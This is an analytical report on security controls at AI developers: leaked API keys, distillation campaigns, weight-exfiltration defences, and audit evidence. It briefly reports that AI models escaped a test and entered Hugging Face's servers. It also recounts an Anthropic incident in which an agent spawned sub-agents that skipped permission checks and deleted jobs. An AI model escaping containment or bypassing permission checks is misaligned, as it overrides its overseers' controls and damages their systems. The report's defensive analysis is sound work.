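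*Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds that a service often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. AI models can also cross a boundary without a person carrying a key or anything else across it. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test in 2026 and entered Hugging Face's servers themselves.

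### Size and the laptop

A 100-character key contains 800 bits. The egress limit of 1 megabit per second would delay a trillion-parameter model by three months, but the key would leave in less than a thousandth of a second. To make the key take a full day, the developer would have to limit the whole network to one bit every 108 seconds, which would make it unusable for work.

Limits on data volume still help after a key is stolen. If the key opens a storage account that holds 1 terabyte of model weights, the thief has to download all of it, and the developer can slow or notice the download.

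Laptops hold many keys, and a thief can copy them without taking the laptop. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 machines that a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 had compromised. The machines held 33,185 different secrets of all kinds, each in about nine places on average. Build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, made up 59% of the machines, and the rest were largely people's own workstations. Disk encryption wouldn't have stopped the program from copying the machines' secrets, because a running computer has already unlocked its disk.

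### What a key opens

A thief with a key that only allows use of a model can run up the owner's bill. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which the bill could have exceeded $46,000 a day.

Other keys open storage or let their holder administer an account, and a single one can do far more damage. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found 119 working keys to the code-sharing site GitHub on public websites. Together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One key opened 3,496 repositories and some opened none, so the number of leaked keys is a poor measure of the harm. In another case, a major international bank had exposed a key with full control of several of its cloud services, including the one that stores its other secrets.

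The link that exposed Microsoft's storage account worked in much the same way as a key of this kind.

The line between keys that only allow use of a model and keys that reveal secrets is less clear in practice. *LM-Scout* describes a provider whose services all shared one key. App developers didn't treat the key as sensitive, although it also gave access to the language model. A key that only allows use can also reveal secrets if outsiders were never supposed to reach the model.

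### Counting leaked keys

Researchers count leaked keys by searching public material for strings in a known format. Many of these strings are not keys or no longer work, so the better studies also test them. Demir and colleagues searched recordings of about 10 million websites from September 2025 and found about 2 million candidate keys. They tested the candidates with harmless requests to 14 services, and 1,748 worked.

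That success rate of 0.09% is misleading, because about 98% of the candidates only resembled GitHub keys. OpenAI's keys have a more distinctive format, and 181 of the 1,037 that the search found still worked. Most of the others were probably real keys that their owners had revoked or replaced.

The table sets this beside two other counts that tested whether the access worked.

| Where | Who counted | Found | Worked when tested |
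|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million websites | Demir and colleagues (academic) | 1,037 OpenAI keys | 181 (17%) |
| 444 iPhone apps with AI features | Gao and colleagues (academic) | 282 apps exposing access to a model | 146 (52%) fully exploitable |
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub | GitGuardian (vendor) | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 (9%) |

The rows measure different things. Gao and colleagues recorded the apps' network traffic and found that only about 54 of the 282 apps sent a plain API key. A third of the 282 sent requests through a server that required no credential. These apps leaked access to a model but not a key, so their developers had nothing to revoke.

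In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) searched 972,546 AI apps on three hosting platforms and found 3,418 different credentials written into the apps' files, though many were not for AI services. One belonged to the team at Replicate, a hosting company. It was in an official app that other people had built on, so the same key appeared in 76 more apps. The researchers also flagged 936 apps whose logs might reveal credentials. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed only 94. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would reveal credentials.

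Only vendors have published totals for public code as a whole. GitGuardian, which sells a remedy for such leaks, counted 1,275,105 leaked AI-service secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. People also published 43% more code changes there, which explains part of the increase, but AI-service secrets still became about 27% more common per change. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), GitGuardian's figures are not a census, because they depend on what its detectors recognize and how it removes duplicates.

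Another vendor, Truffle Security, counted about 12,000 working keys and passwords in a December 2024 archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data, according to *Position* (2025). Demir and colleagues think that count is probably inflated because it includes keys that are safe to publish. Truffle Security's method would have missed keys that appear only after a page has loaded.

All these searches have two gaps that matter for AI developers. Most of the keys belong to customers who build products on someone else's model, so the counts show how programmers in general handle keys, not how often OpenAI or Google leaks its own. The searches also cover only public material, and an employee who steals a key has no reason to publish it, so the counts mainly reflect carelessness, as the records of lost laptops do.

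### A leaked key at xAI

In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an API key in a public GitHub repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. They included unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and some that appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian's automated system warned the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told GitGuardian to file a report through xAI's bug bounty program. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity reported the removal but not whether or when xAI revoked the key.

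One employee's mistake was enough to expose the key. An outside company noticed the leak and first warned that employee, who may not have passed the warning on. In principle, xAI could have seen strangers' requests in its logs, but the key identified every request as the employee's. xAI could have revoked the key at any point in those two months.

xAI had a second leak that July. A key that opened more than four dozen of its models was published by Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. Elez didn't work for xAI, so better habits among xAI's own staff wouldn't have prevented it.

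### Deleting a key is not revoking it

Taking down a page that shows a key doesn't disable the key, so anyone who copied it or finds the page in an archive can still use it. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of exposed keys and tracked the results daily. Within two weeks, exposures on websites had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked.

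Most of these owners had been told exactly which key was exposed and where. Without a warning, exposures lasted 12 months on average. Some owners may have thought deletion was enough, and others may have used the same key in several products, which would all have stopped working if they revoked it.

GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The 17% figure for OpenAI keys on websites is compatible with this, because the website search included old keys that had stopped working some time before, while GitGuardian tracked only secrets it already knew to be valid.

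Fixing a leak in an app can be harder still. Gao and colleagues report that 72% of the vulnerable iPhone apps were still exploitable three months after they told the developers. They say they retested all 282 apps but count only 66 as still exploitable. Since 66 is 72% of about 92, the rate probably comes from a smaller group.

Revocation is therefore a strong remedy, but owners often don't use it. An AI developer can revoke a leaked key more easily than most owners can, because it runs the service that accepts the key and doesn't have to wait for the employee or customer who leaked it. Credentials that expire quickly would reduce the need for revocation.

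### How ability leaves through the service

A model's answers can also be valuable to a competitor. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher":

1. They write or collect prompts that cover the abilities they want, such as solving programming problems.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, including any reasoning it shows.
3. They discard answers that are wrong or badly written.
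4. They train the student to produce the remaining answers when it sees the same prompts.

The last step trains the student to answer as the teacher would by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.2.

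Companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. Outsiders usually get only the words the larger model chose, but the company can also record the probability it gave to every possible token, which teaches the smaller model more.

Volume limits are little help here either. Suppose a competitor collects 5 billion tokens over six months. At four bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes. The average rate is about 10 kilobits per second, a hundredth of the 1-megabit-per-second egress limit. A developer can't simply block this traffic, because its customers pay for answers.

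### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which is responsible for the security of US civilian networks, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government is probably aware of this. It also accuses them of using intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and of sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

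Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. The pattern would therefore be clearer across accounts than in any one of them. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies.

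The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The volume of data neither proves nor disproves this. Five billion tokens would be 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training set, far too little to supply most of what a model learns. But the later stages of training use much less data, and they shape the abilities the advisory says the companies wanted, such as reasoning, software engineering and acting as an agent.

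Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of its models that DeepSeek released later. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These details don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as evidence of wrongdoing.

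### The companies' replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

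Moonshot had already answered a similar charge in July, when the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot's head of enterprise business denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original design work (李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Other researchers said the charge lacked evidence (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

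A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 only about two weeks later (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The short gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data in training. Two weeks would be enough time to collect answers and use them in a last round of training.

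The advisory calls distillation legitimate and useful, so it doesn't dispute the commerce ministry's point about the technique; the disagreement is about access. A company can distill its own model, or one whose license allows it, without taking anything the owner meant to withhold. But if it uses false accounts to get answers the developer has refused to sell it, it breaks the terms of use, even though the training is identical. That distillation is common is no defense, because the accusation is about how the company got the answers and doesn't treat distillation itself as theft.

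### What the developer can take back

Leaked keys and answers used for distillation both get outside a developer's systems easily, but the developer can revoke only the keys. Once it identifies a distillation campaign, it can close the accounts to stop further collection, but the competitor keeps the answers it already has. If the student model trained on those answers is finished and its weights are public, destroying the answers would not remove the model from circulation.

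Distillation is also harder to notice than a leaked key, which may turn up in a public search. Distillation requests can look like ordinary work and come through several providers, each of which sees only some of them. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This can limit the value of answers even after they leave the developer, which revoking an account can't do. But it only works on answers sent after the developer becomes suspicious, and a customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

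## Which perimeter controls carry over to AI developers

AI developers can use most of the controls that other companies use against lost laptops and dishonest employees. How much each control helps depends on how large the asset is, whether it stays in one place, and whether it can be canceled after it leaves the firm.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard the company adopted for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The standard added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles. It is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", meaning employees without access to the systems that process model weights. It excludes states that specifically target the company. It also excludes employees who have or can request that access, so it doesn't claim to stop the people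 best placed to copy the weights onto a drive. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

In February 2026, Anthropic named ten notable controls on model weights. Its August risk report also lists ten, but the public version redacts caveats on six without identifying which six, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

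Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matches most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks to one of RAND's security levels and leaves the choice of controls open. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes its controls in general terms, such as giving people only the access their work requires.

### Device encryption and remote wiping

Disk encryption makes everything on a laptop unreadable without the password, which protects the files on a locked laptop from the moment it is lost. With remote wiping, the employer sends a command that erases the files, or the key needed to read them, when the missing laptop next goes online. This works only if the employee reports the loss and the thief lets the laptop connect, so remote wiping is mainly useful when the thief might know the password.

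In RAND's framework for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put disk encryption and device management software, which can usually send a wipe command, at level 2. At level 3, the developer manages the encryption centrally and checks that each device complies, so it no longer has to trust employees to leave encryption on.

Anthropic's ten controls don't include disk encryption or remote wiping. The company does consider the theft of employees' devices and manages its laptops' settings, so it may think encryption too ordinary to mention. Another possible reason is that the ten controls concern model weights, which shouldn't be on laptops.

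Employees keep code, documents and small datasets on laptops. Encryption protects these just as well as it protects a hospital's patient records, but it does not stop the laptop's user from copying them.

### Blocking removable media

An employer can set its computers to refuse all portable drives, to read from drives but not write to them, or to accept only encrypted drives it has issued. Blocking writing stops files from leaving on a drive, but malicious software could still come in on one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban removable drives at level 3 and all external devices in secure research areas at level 4.

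Anthropic's published lists don't mention a ban on drives. They do include device authorization, which lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights. This prevents an employee from downloading weights straight to a personal laptop. But someone with access could download them to an approved laptop and then copy them to a drive, unless the laptop blocks drives. Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets only approved software run on employees' devices. This can stop malicious software that arrives on a drive, but it doesn't prevent someone from copying files to the drive with approved software.

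Blocking drives is most useful for weights and large datasets, because a drive is the easiest way to move a big file once the network limits transfers. It does little to protect a training recipe that fits in an email. It is also hard to apply where people need drives for their work, for example to carry files between separated networks. A developer may have to allow drives on a few machines, which need the closest monitoring.

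### An inventory of every copy

An inventory of the weights records where each copy is, who made it, why, and when to delete it. Automatic scans can then look for copies that aren't on the list. The simplest scan identifies a file by its fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. Changing one bit changes the fingerprint, so this scan would miss compressed or split copies. Searching for any unexplained large file would find more of these copies, but staff would also have to check many legitimate backups and datasets.

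An inventory helps the developer delete copies nobody needs and notice new ones, but it can't stop anyone from making a copy. One of Anthropic's published controls does block copying, by preventing its cloud systems from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. That protects against a careless or malicious upload within those systems, but not against a copy on a drive.

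Noticing a copy also requires complete records, which Anthropic doesn't yet have. Its October 2026 roadmap includes the goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development work and uses AI systems to search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

In an incident described in the August risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert the company.

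Inventories work less well for know-how. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include sensitivity labels, watermarks and tracking for documents, and tags that restrict what a computer can do with a file. These measures can't track what someone has learned from a document. An inventory of API credentials is more useful, because an owner who knows where a key is used can avoid breaking a product by replacing the key everywhere before revoking it.

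### Two-person approval

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Anthropic also uses this system for other sensitive resources. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its storage for research weights required approval from more than one person.

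The value of two-person approval depends on the two people being independent. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over a researcher's account and the same chance of taking over the approver's. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. But the attacker may not need the approver's account if the approver accepts a false request that looks routine. If approvers reject only one such request in five, the second person lowers the attacker's chance from 2% to 1.6%.

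Two-person approval is also weak against a researcher with a good reason to use the weights, because the approver can judge the request but can't see what the researcher does afterward. Anthropic counts anyone who can request temporary access as a sophisticated insider, so it doesn't claim that ASL-3 stops the people who use the approval system.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can do the work of large research teams. By then, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

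An engineer who could rewrite the approval software could get around it, so Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to the code for weights and security systems. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that the reviews don't slow engineers down too much.

### Egress limits

With a low enough cap on outgoing data, stealing a large model over the network takes months instead of hours. In 2025, Anthropic called its caps preliminary and experimental, and said most of its other main controls followed established practice. The caps had already helped, because to set them Anthropic had to learn what data normally left its systems, which made unusual transfers easier to notice. It expected the caps to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very hard.

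OpenAI described a different kind of egress control in 2024. Its research network allows connections only to approved destinations, regardless of how much data is sent. Such a list limits where a patient thief who stays under a cap can send data, and a cap slows a thief who has their own account with an approved storage service.

Egress limits are hardest to set on machines that serve customers, because those machines have to send out answers all day. A service that produces a million tokens per second sends about 32 megabits of text per second, which is fast enough to transfer a terabyte of weights in about three days. The developer therefore needs much lower limits on the machines and connections that don't send answers to customers, and a way to check that the traffic on the others consists of answers.

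A developer could also isolate the network that holds the weights. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much they would slow work down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put off the physical security that would go with them. The delay matters because people on an isolated network have to move files by hand, usually on portable drives.

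### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Confidential computing, which keeps a running model's weights unreadable even to the server's administrators, typically works like this:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the server.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
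4. If both checks succeed, the service sends the decryption key to the protected part of the processor, which decrypts the weights only there.

This works only if the chip's built-in key stays secret, the protected area has no serious flaw, and the approved software can't be made to output the weights. The last condition is realistic for a finished model that only answers questions. It is much harder to meet in research, where people constantly change the software and may need to examine the weights directly. The method therefore suits rented data centers and customers' servers better than a research cluster.

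Datasets can get the same protection during processing. The hardware can also hide a program's code from a server's administrators, but not from the engineers who wrote it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing at every stage of research and development, and a trial in which even researchers would use models only through an API, without access to the weights. That April it instead started two other long-term security projects, the isolated-network prototype and a method for checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The checking method can reveal tampering but can't stop someone from copying the weights.

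### Short-lived credentials

Anthropic requires employees with privileged cloud access to log in again every hour. A credential stolen at a random moment will therefore work for about 30 minutes on average, unless the thief can renew it. That makes it much less useful to a thief than a credential that works until somebody revokes it.

That exception matters because malware on the employee's computer may be able to steal each new credential. Anthropic adds two controls that make stolen credentials less useful. Its physical security keys work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture a usable login. Its systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This would stop a thief outside the approved network, but not one who controls an employee's computer inside it.

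These controls protect the credentials of Anthropic's own staff. A key held by a contractor or customer can still be misused for much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

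Containing the access took 90 minutes, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for more than 12 days. Shorter-lived keys might not have helped, because contractors who could exploit the flaw once could perhaps have done so again to get a new key.

### Checks when staff leave

When an employee resigns, the employer can close their accounts, revoke their keys, take back their devices and check the logs for unusual copying. Timing can determine whether these steps prevent a leak. If OpenAI is right that a former employee sent some files to personal accounts just after midnight on their last day, closing their work accounts the evening before could have stopped that transfer.

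The log review is useful only if it goes back far enough. Linwei Ding uploaded most of the files from Google more than six months before resigning, so a review of only the last 30 days would have missed them. The later download to a personal computer wouldn't have appeared in Google's records, because the files came from Ding's own cloud account.

Checks during employment can find thefts sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 4 includes mandatory vacations and job rotation, which banks have long used to uncover fraud. While the usual operator is away, a colleague does the work and may notice an unexplained copy or transfer. In February 2026, Anthropic was considering a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, but the trial wasn't one of the two projects the company chose.

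Checks on departing employees work best for credentials, because the employer can cancel every account and key it knows about. They may also find stolen weights or datasets. To protect know-how, the employer can recover documents and remind the employee of a nondisclosure agreement. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have employees sign a separate agreement for each area of secret research. This makes it clearer what employees may not reveal and could help in court, but they still remember the methods.

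### The EU's measures for unreleased weights

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and its security measures apply only to models advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that signatories agree to protect these models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life.

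A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop, and its protections then depend on that goal, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The goal must cover insiders as well as outside attackers. For weights that the developer hasn't released, the Code's measures are:

- a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored
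- access controls that prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices, with an alert if it happens
- strong encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, with the keys in secure hardware
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- restricted physical access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces, with inspections for unauthorized people and devices

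A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

The rule on unmanaged devices addresses the route Westland thought employees were using. A personal USB drive is an unmanaged device, so copying weights onto one should fail or at least set off an alert. The computer holding the weights has to send that alert, because the drive can't. An alert sent after the copy has finished may identify the thief without getting the weights back.

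The rule on transit doesn't ban drives either. A developer could send weights to a data center on a portable drive if the copy was authorized, registered and encrypted. This is sensible because someone who steals the drive from the courier can't read the weights without the key. The danger is greater if the courier, or someone at either end, can also get the key.

The Code separately calls for a policy on removable media, mainly to keep malicious software out. It also calls for background checks on people who could access the weights, and limits on how fast software with access to them can output data. These measures are more specific about copies than Anthropic's ten published controls, which don't include an inventory. But they protect weights, so a training recipe on an engineer's laptop gets only the general protections against intruders.

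The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. That is reasonable when a thief would gain little from the model that they couldn't already download, although the developer may still have spent a lot to train it.

### Controls and assets compared

The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each control works. No developer has published measurements of how many thefts each one prevents.

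| Control | Model weights | Datasets | Know-how | API credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device encryption and remote wiping | Little, if no copies are on laptops | Good for copies on lost laptops | Good for files on lost laptops | Some; revocation is safer |
| Blocking removable media | Good | Good for large sets | Little | Little |
| Inventory of every copy | Good, if scans find altered copies | Some | Little | Good; shows what to revoke |
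| Two-person approval | Good against outsiders, weak against approved users | Some | Little | Some, for powerful keys |
| Egress limits | Good | Good for large sets only | None | None |
| Encryption in use | Good for finished models | Some | Little | Little |
| Short-lived credentials | Some; limits stolen access | Some; limits stolen access | Little | Good |
| Checks when staff leave | Some | Some | Little beyond documents | Good |

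The controls in the table work well for weights because the files are very large and few people need a copy. A developer can limit how fast weights leave the network, block their storage in unapproved places and require a second person to approve access. Most of this protection disappears if the developer lets copies spread, so an inventory and storage limits are worth having even if they sound basic.

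Credentials are too small and too widely copied for limits on volume or location to protect them, but the developer can revoke a stolen key without finding the thief.

AI developers can't slow know-how down at the network exit or revoke it. Encryption protects the documents that record it, and dividing secret work among teams limits what one person can reveal, but none of the eight controls does much about what people remember.

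How well these controls protect a dataset depends on its size. A 40-terabyte collection of text can get nearly the same protection as weights, but a small file of expert-written examples is almost as easy to leak as a page of notes. The developer can at least keep that file on a server and record who opens it.

### What the controls cost

Requiring approval for access to weights makes researchers wait. If 40 researchers each make three requests a week and wait ten minutes each time, together they lose 20 hours of work a week, plus the approvers' time. That loss is modest if it protects a valuable model, but it grows quickly when the approver is asleep in another time zone or an experiment needs a new request every hour.

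Stricter controls would change daily work much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints from level 3 up, although companies in defense contracting and other regulated industries already work this way. Level 4 would rule out AI coding assistants that don't run locally. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against states.

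Limiting access also limits who can do research. A developer that restricts its weights to 20 people will lose ideas from others who could have worked with them, and the 20 may become a bottleneck. Background checks further reduce the pool of possible employees. An interface that lets researchers run experiments without copying the weights would help, but it would have to support nearly everything they want to do.

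If a control slows staff down, they will ask for exceptions or find workarounds, as employees elsewhere did when approved drives and networks were too slow. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls. The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster could skip permission checks because old instructions were still in use. Even a control that most people follow can therefore have gaps where someone needed to get work done.

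Competition makes developers less willing to bear these costs alone. Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models reach certain dangerous capabilities, but it commits the company only to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The company argues that a developer that held back while others went ahead could make the world less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports a rather negative first reaction to the rewrite that separated industry recommendations from the company's own commitments, but finds that Anthropic wasn't lowering any of its existing protections.

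Controls on other routes could also make weights a more attractive target. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicts that stricter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation will increase the incentive to steal weights, because they make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways. The displacement it predicts involves outside attackers rather than employees with portable drives. The reason is plausible, but Anthropic gives no count of attempted thefts before and after it tightened those checks.

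## What a security audit of an AI developer could show

Outsiders mostly learn about an AI developer's controls from the developer itself. An independent audit could check what the developer says, and Illinois will require one every year from 2028. The Sarbanes-Oxley record is probably more useful as a guide to such audits than as evidence about portable devices. An auditor's opinion that a firm's controls are effective covers only the controls the auditor examined, and only the risk that they let serious errors into the accounts, but Westland treated it as a sign of strict controls in general.

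### What Section 404 reports fault in IT systems

Auditors do test computer systems, because a company's accounts come out of them. Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007), in *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control*, sorted 254 IT-related material weaknesses from the Section 404 reports of 109 companies, mostly for 2004:

- access controls (72)
- control over changes to software and systems (32)
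- missing documentation (18)
- spreadsheets (16)
- backup and disaster recovery (15)
- one person holding duties that the company should have split (15)
- controls within particular applications, such as billing (7)
- other (79)

Some access controls protect against theft, such as closing the accounts of dismissed employees, which a few companies had failed to do. More often, employees could get into financial applications and enter transactions that weren't part of their job. At Computer Network Technology, staff could make wrong entries in the inventory accounts, which contributed to material errors in the company's financial statements.

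Altering a record can cause an accounting error, but copying it usually can't, because the original stays the same. A stolen laptop or a copied model can therefore fall outside these reports. An engineer who took a model's weights on a drive might cost the company a great deal in future sales, but that would be a business loss, not an accounting error.

The problems listed in IPIX Corporation's report included a failure to back up data "onto removable media (e.g., tape or portable disk)" and store the copies offsite. The obvious fix was to put company records on tapes or discs and send them out of the building. If a courier then lost one, it would count as a portable-device breach on the breach list. This is only one company, but it suggests another way a company could have both an effective opinion and a device breach without any employee getting around a control.

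The list has limits. It covers only weaknesses that companies reported, and the reports are more than 20 years old. One researcher sorted the cases and put almost a third of them under "other", and some of those may be closer to data theft.

### Better audits and fewer breaches

An audit with a narrow purpose can still improve security. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) found that companies became less likely to have a data breach after their auditors improved. The same systems often hold both financial records and customer data, so testing that protects one may protect the other.

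Liu looked for events that changed the auditor without changing the client, because careful companies may choose careful auditors, which would skew a comparison between the clients of good and bad auditors. The first event was an inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies and inspected different auditors in different years. The second was a breach at one client, which could teach the auditor something useful to its other clients. The published article used inspections that found deficiencies in how auditors tested IT. The figures below come from an April 2023 working paper of the same title (Liu 2023), which used each auditor's first inspection instead.

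The working paper covers 55,827 company-years, each of which is one company in one year. Its breaches come from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, as Westland's did, but Liu matched 1,214 of them to public companies, compared with Westland's 213. The main regression is:

breach = α × event + baseline for each company-auditor pair + effect of the year + company characteristics

The outcome is 1 if the company had any breach that year and 0 otherwise. "Event" changes from 0 to 1 once the auditor has had its first inspection or learned from another client's breach. Each company-auditor pair has its own baseline, so α measures how breach risk changed for companies that kept the same auditor, relative to companies whose auditors had not yet been through the event.

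After a first inspection, the probability of a breach in a given year fell by 0.4 percentage points (significant only at the 10% level). After one of an auditor's clients had a breach, the probability fell by 0.7 points for that auditor's clients in other states (significant at the 1% level). About 1.2% of company-years had a breach, so these are relative reductions of about a third and more than half. Liu reports reductions of 20% and 40%, which don't fit that breach rate.

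The inspection result is the weaker one. About 91% of the company-years came after a first inspection, so the estimate depends heavily on the remaining 9%, mainly at clients of small auditors. Breaches also began to fall in the year before the inspection. Liu suggests that some companies were already strengthening their controls, but the early fall may also mean that something else had changed. The learning result took at least two years to appear, which leaves time for other changes too. A slightly better check of the accounts is unlikely to have prevented half of all breaches, although a smaller effect is quite believable.

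Liu also interviewed 36 people, including accounting firm partners, internal auditors and regulators, about how audits could have this effect. All of them said that detecting breaches wasn't an external auditor's main job. Their accounts suggested two mechanisms:

- **Information.** An auditor who finds a weakness in a financial system alerts the client to similar weaknesses elsewhere.
- **Incentives.** A company that expects an auditor to test its controls builds better ones, and it is hard to build them for financial data alone.

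If the information mechanism matters, the effect should be larger at companies with closely connected systems. After auditors learned from a breach, the fall was 0.9 points at companies with more integrated systems and 0.4 points at others, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The evidence for incentives is somewhat better. The fall was 1.0 points at companies with larger audit committees, or with directors who specialized in risk or technology. Other companies had no significant change, and the difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be chance.

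### What Liu's results mean for displacement

Liu counted breaches of every type, including lost and stolen devices, and the total fell. If better controls had only moved leaks from one route to another, the total would have stayed the same, so the fall is evidence that the controls prevented some leaks, at least among breaches that become public.

Liu also found that breaches not involving hacking, such as lost devices, dishonest insiders and misdirected emails, fell slightly more than hacking breaches. A shift from networks to portable devices should have produced the opposite. Liu warns against reading much into the difference, because the non-hacking group made up about three quarters of the breaches, which gave its test more statistical power.

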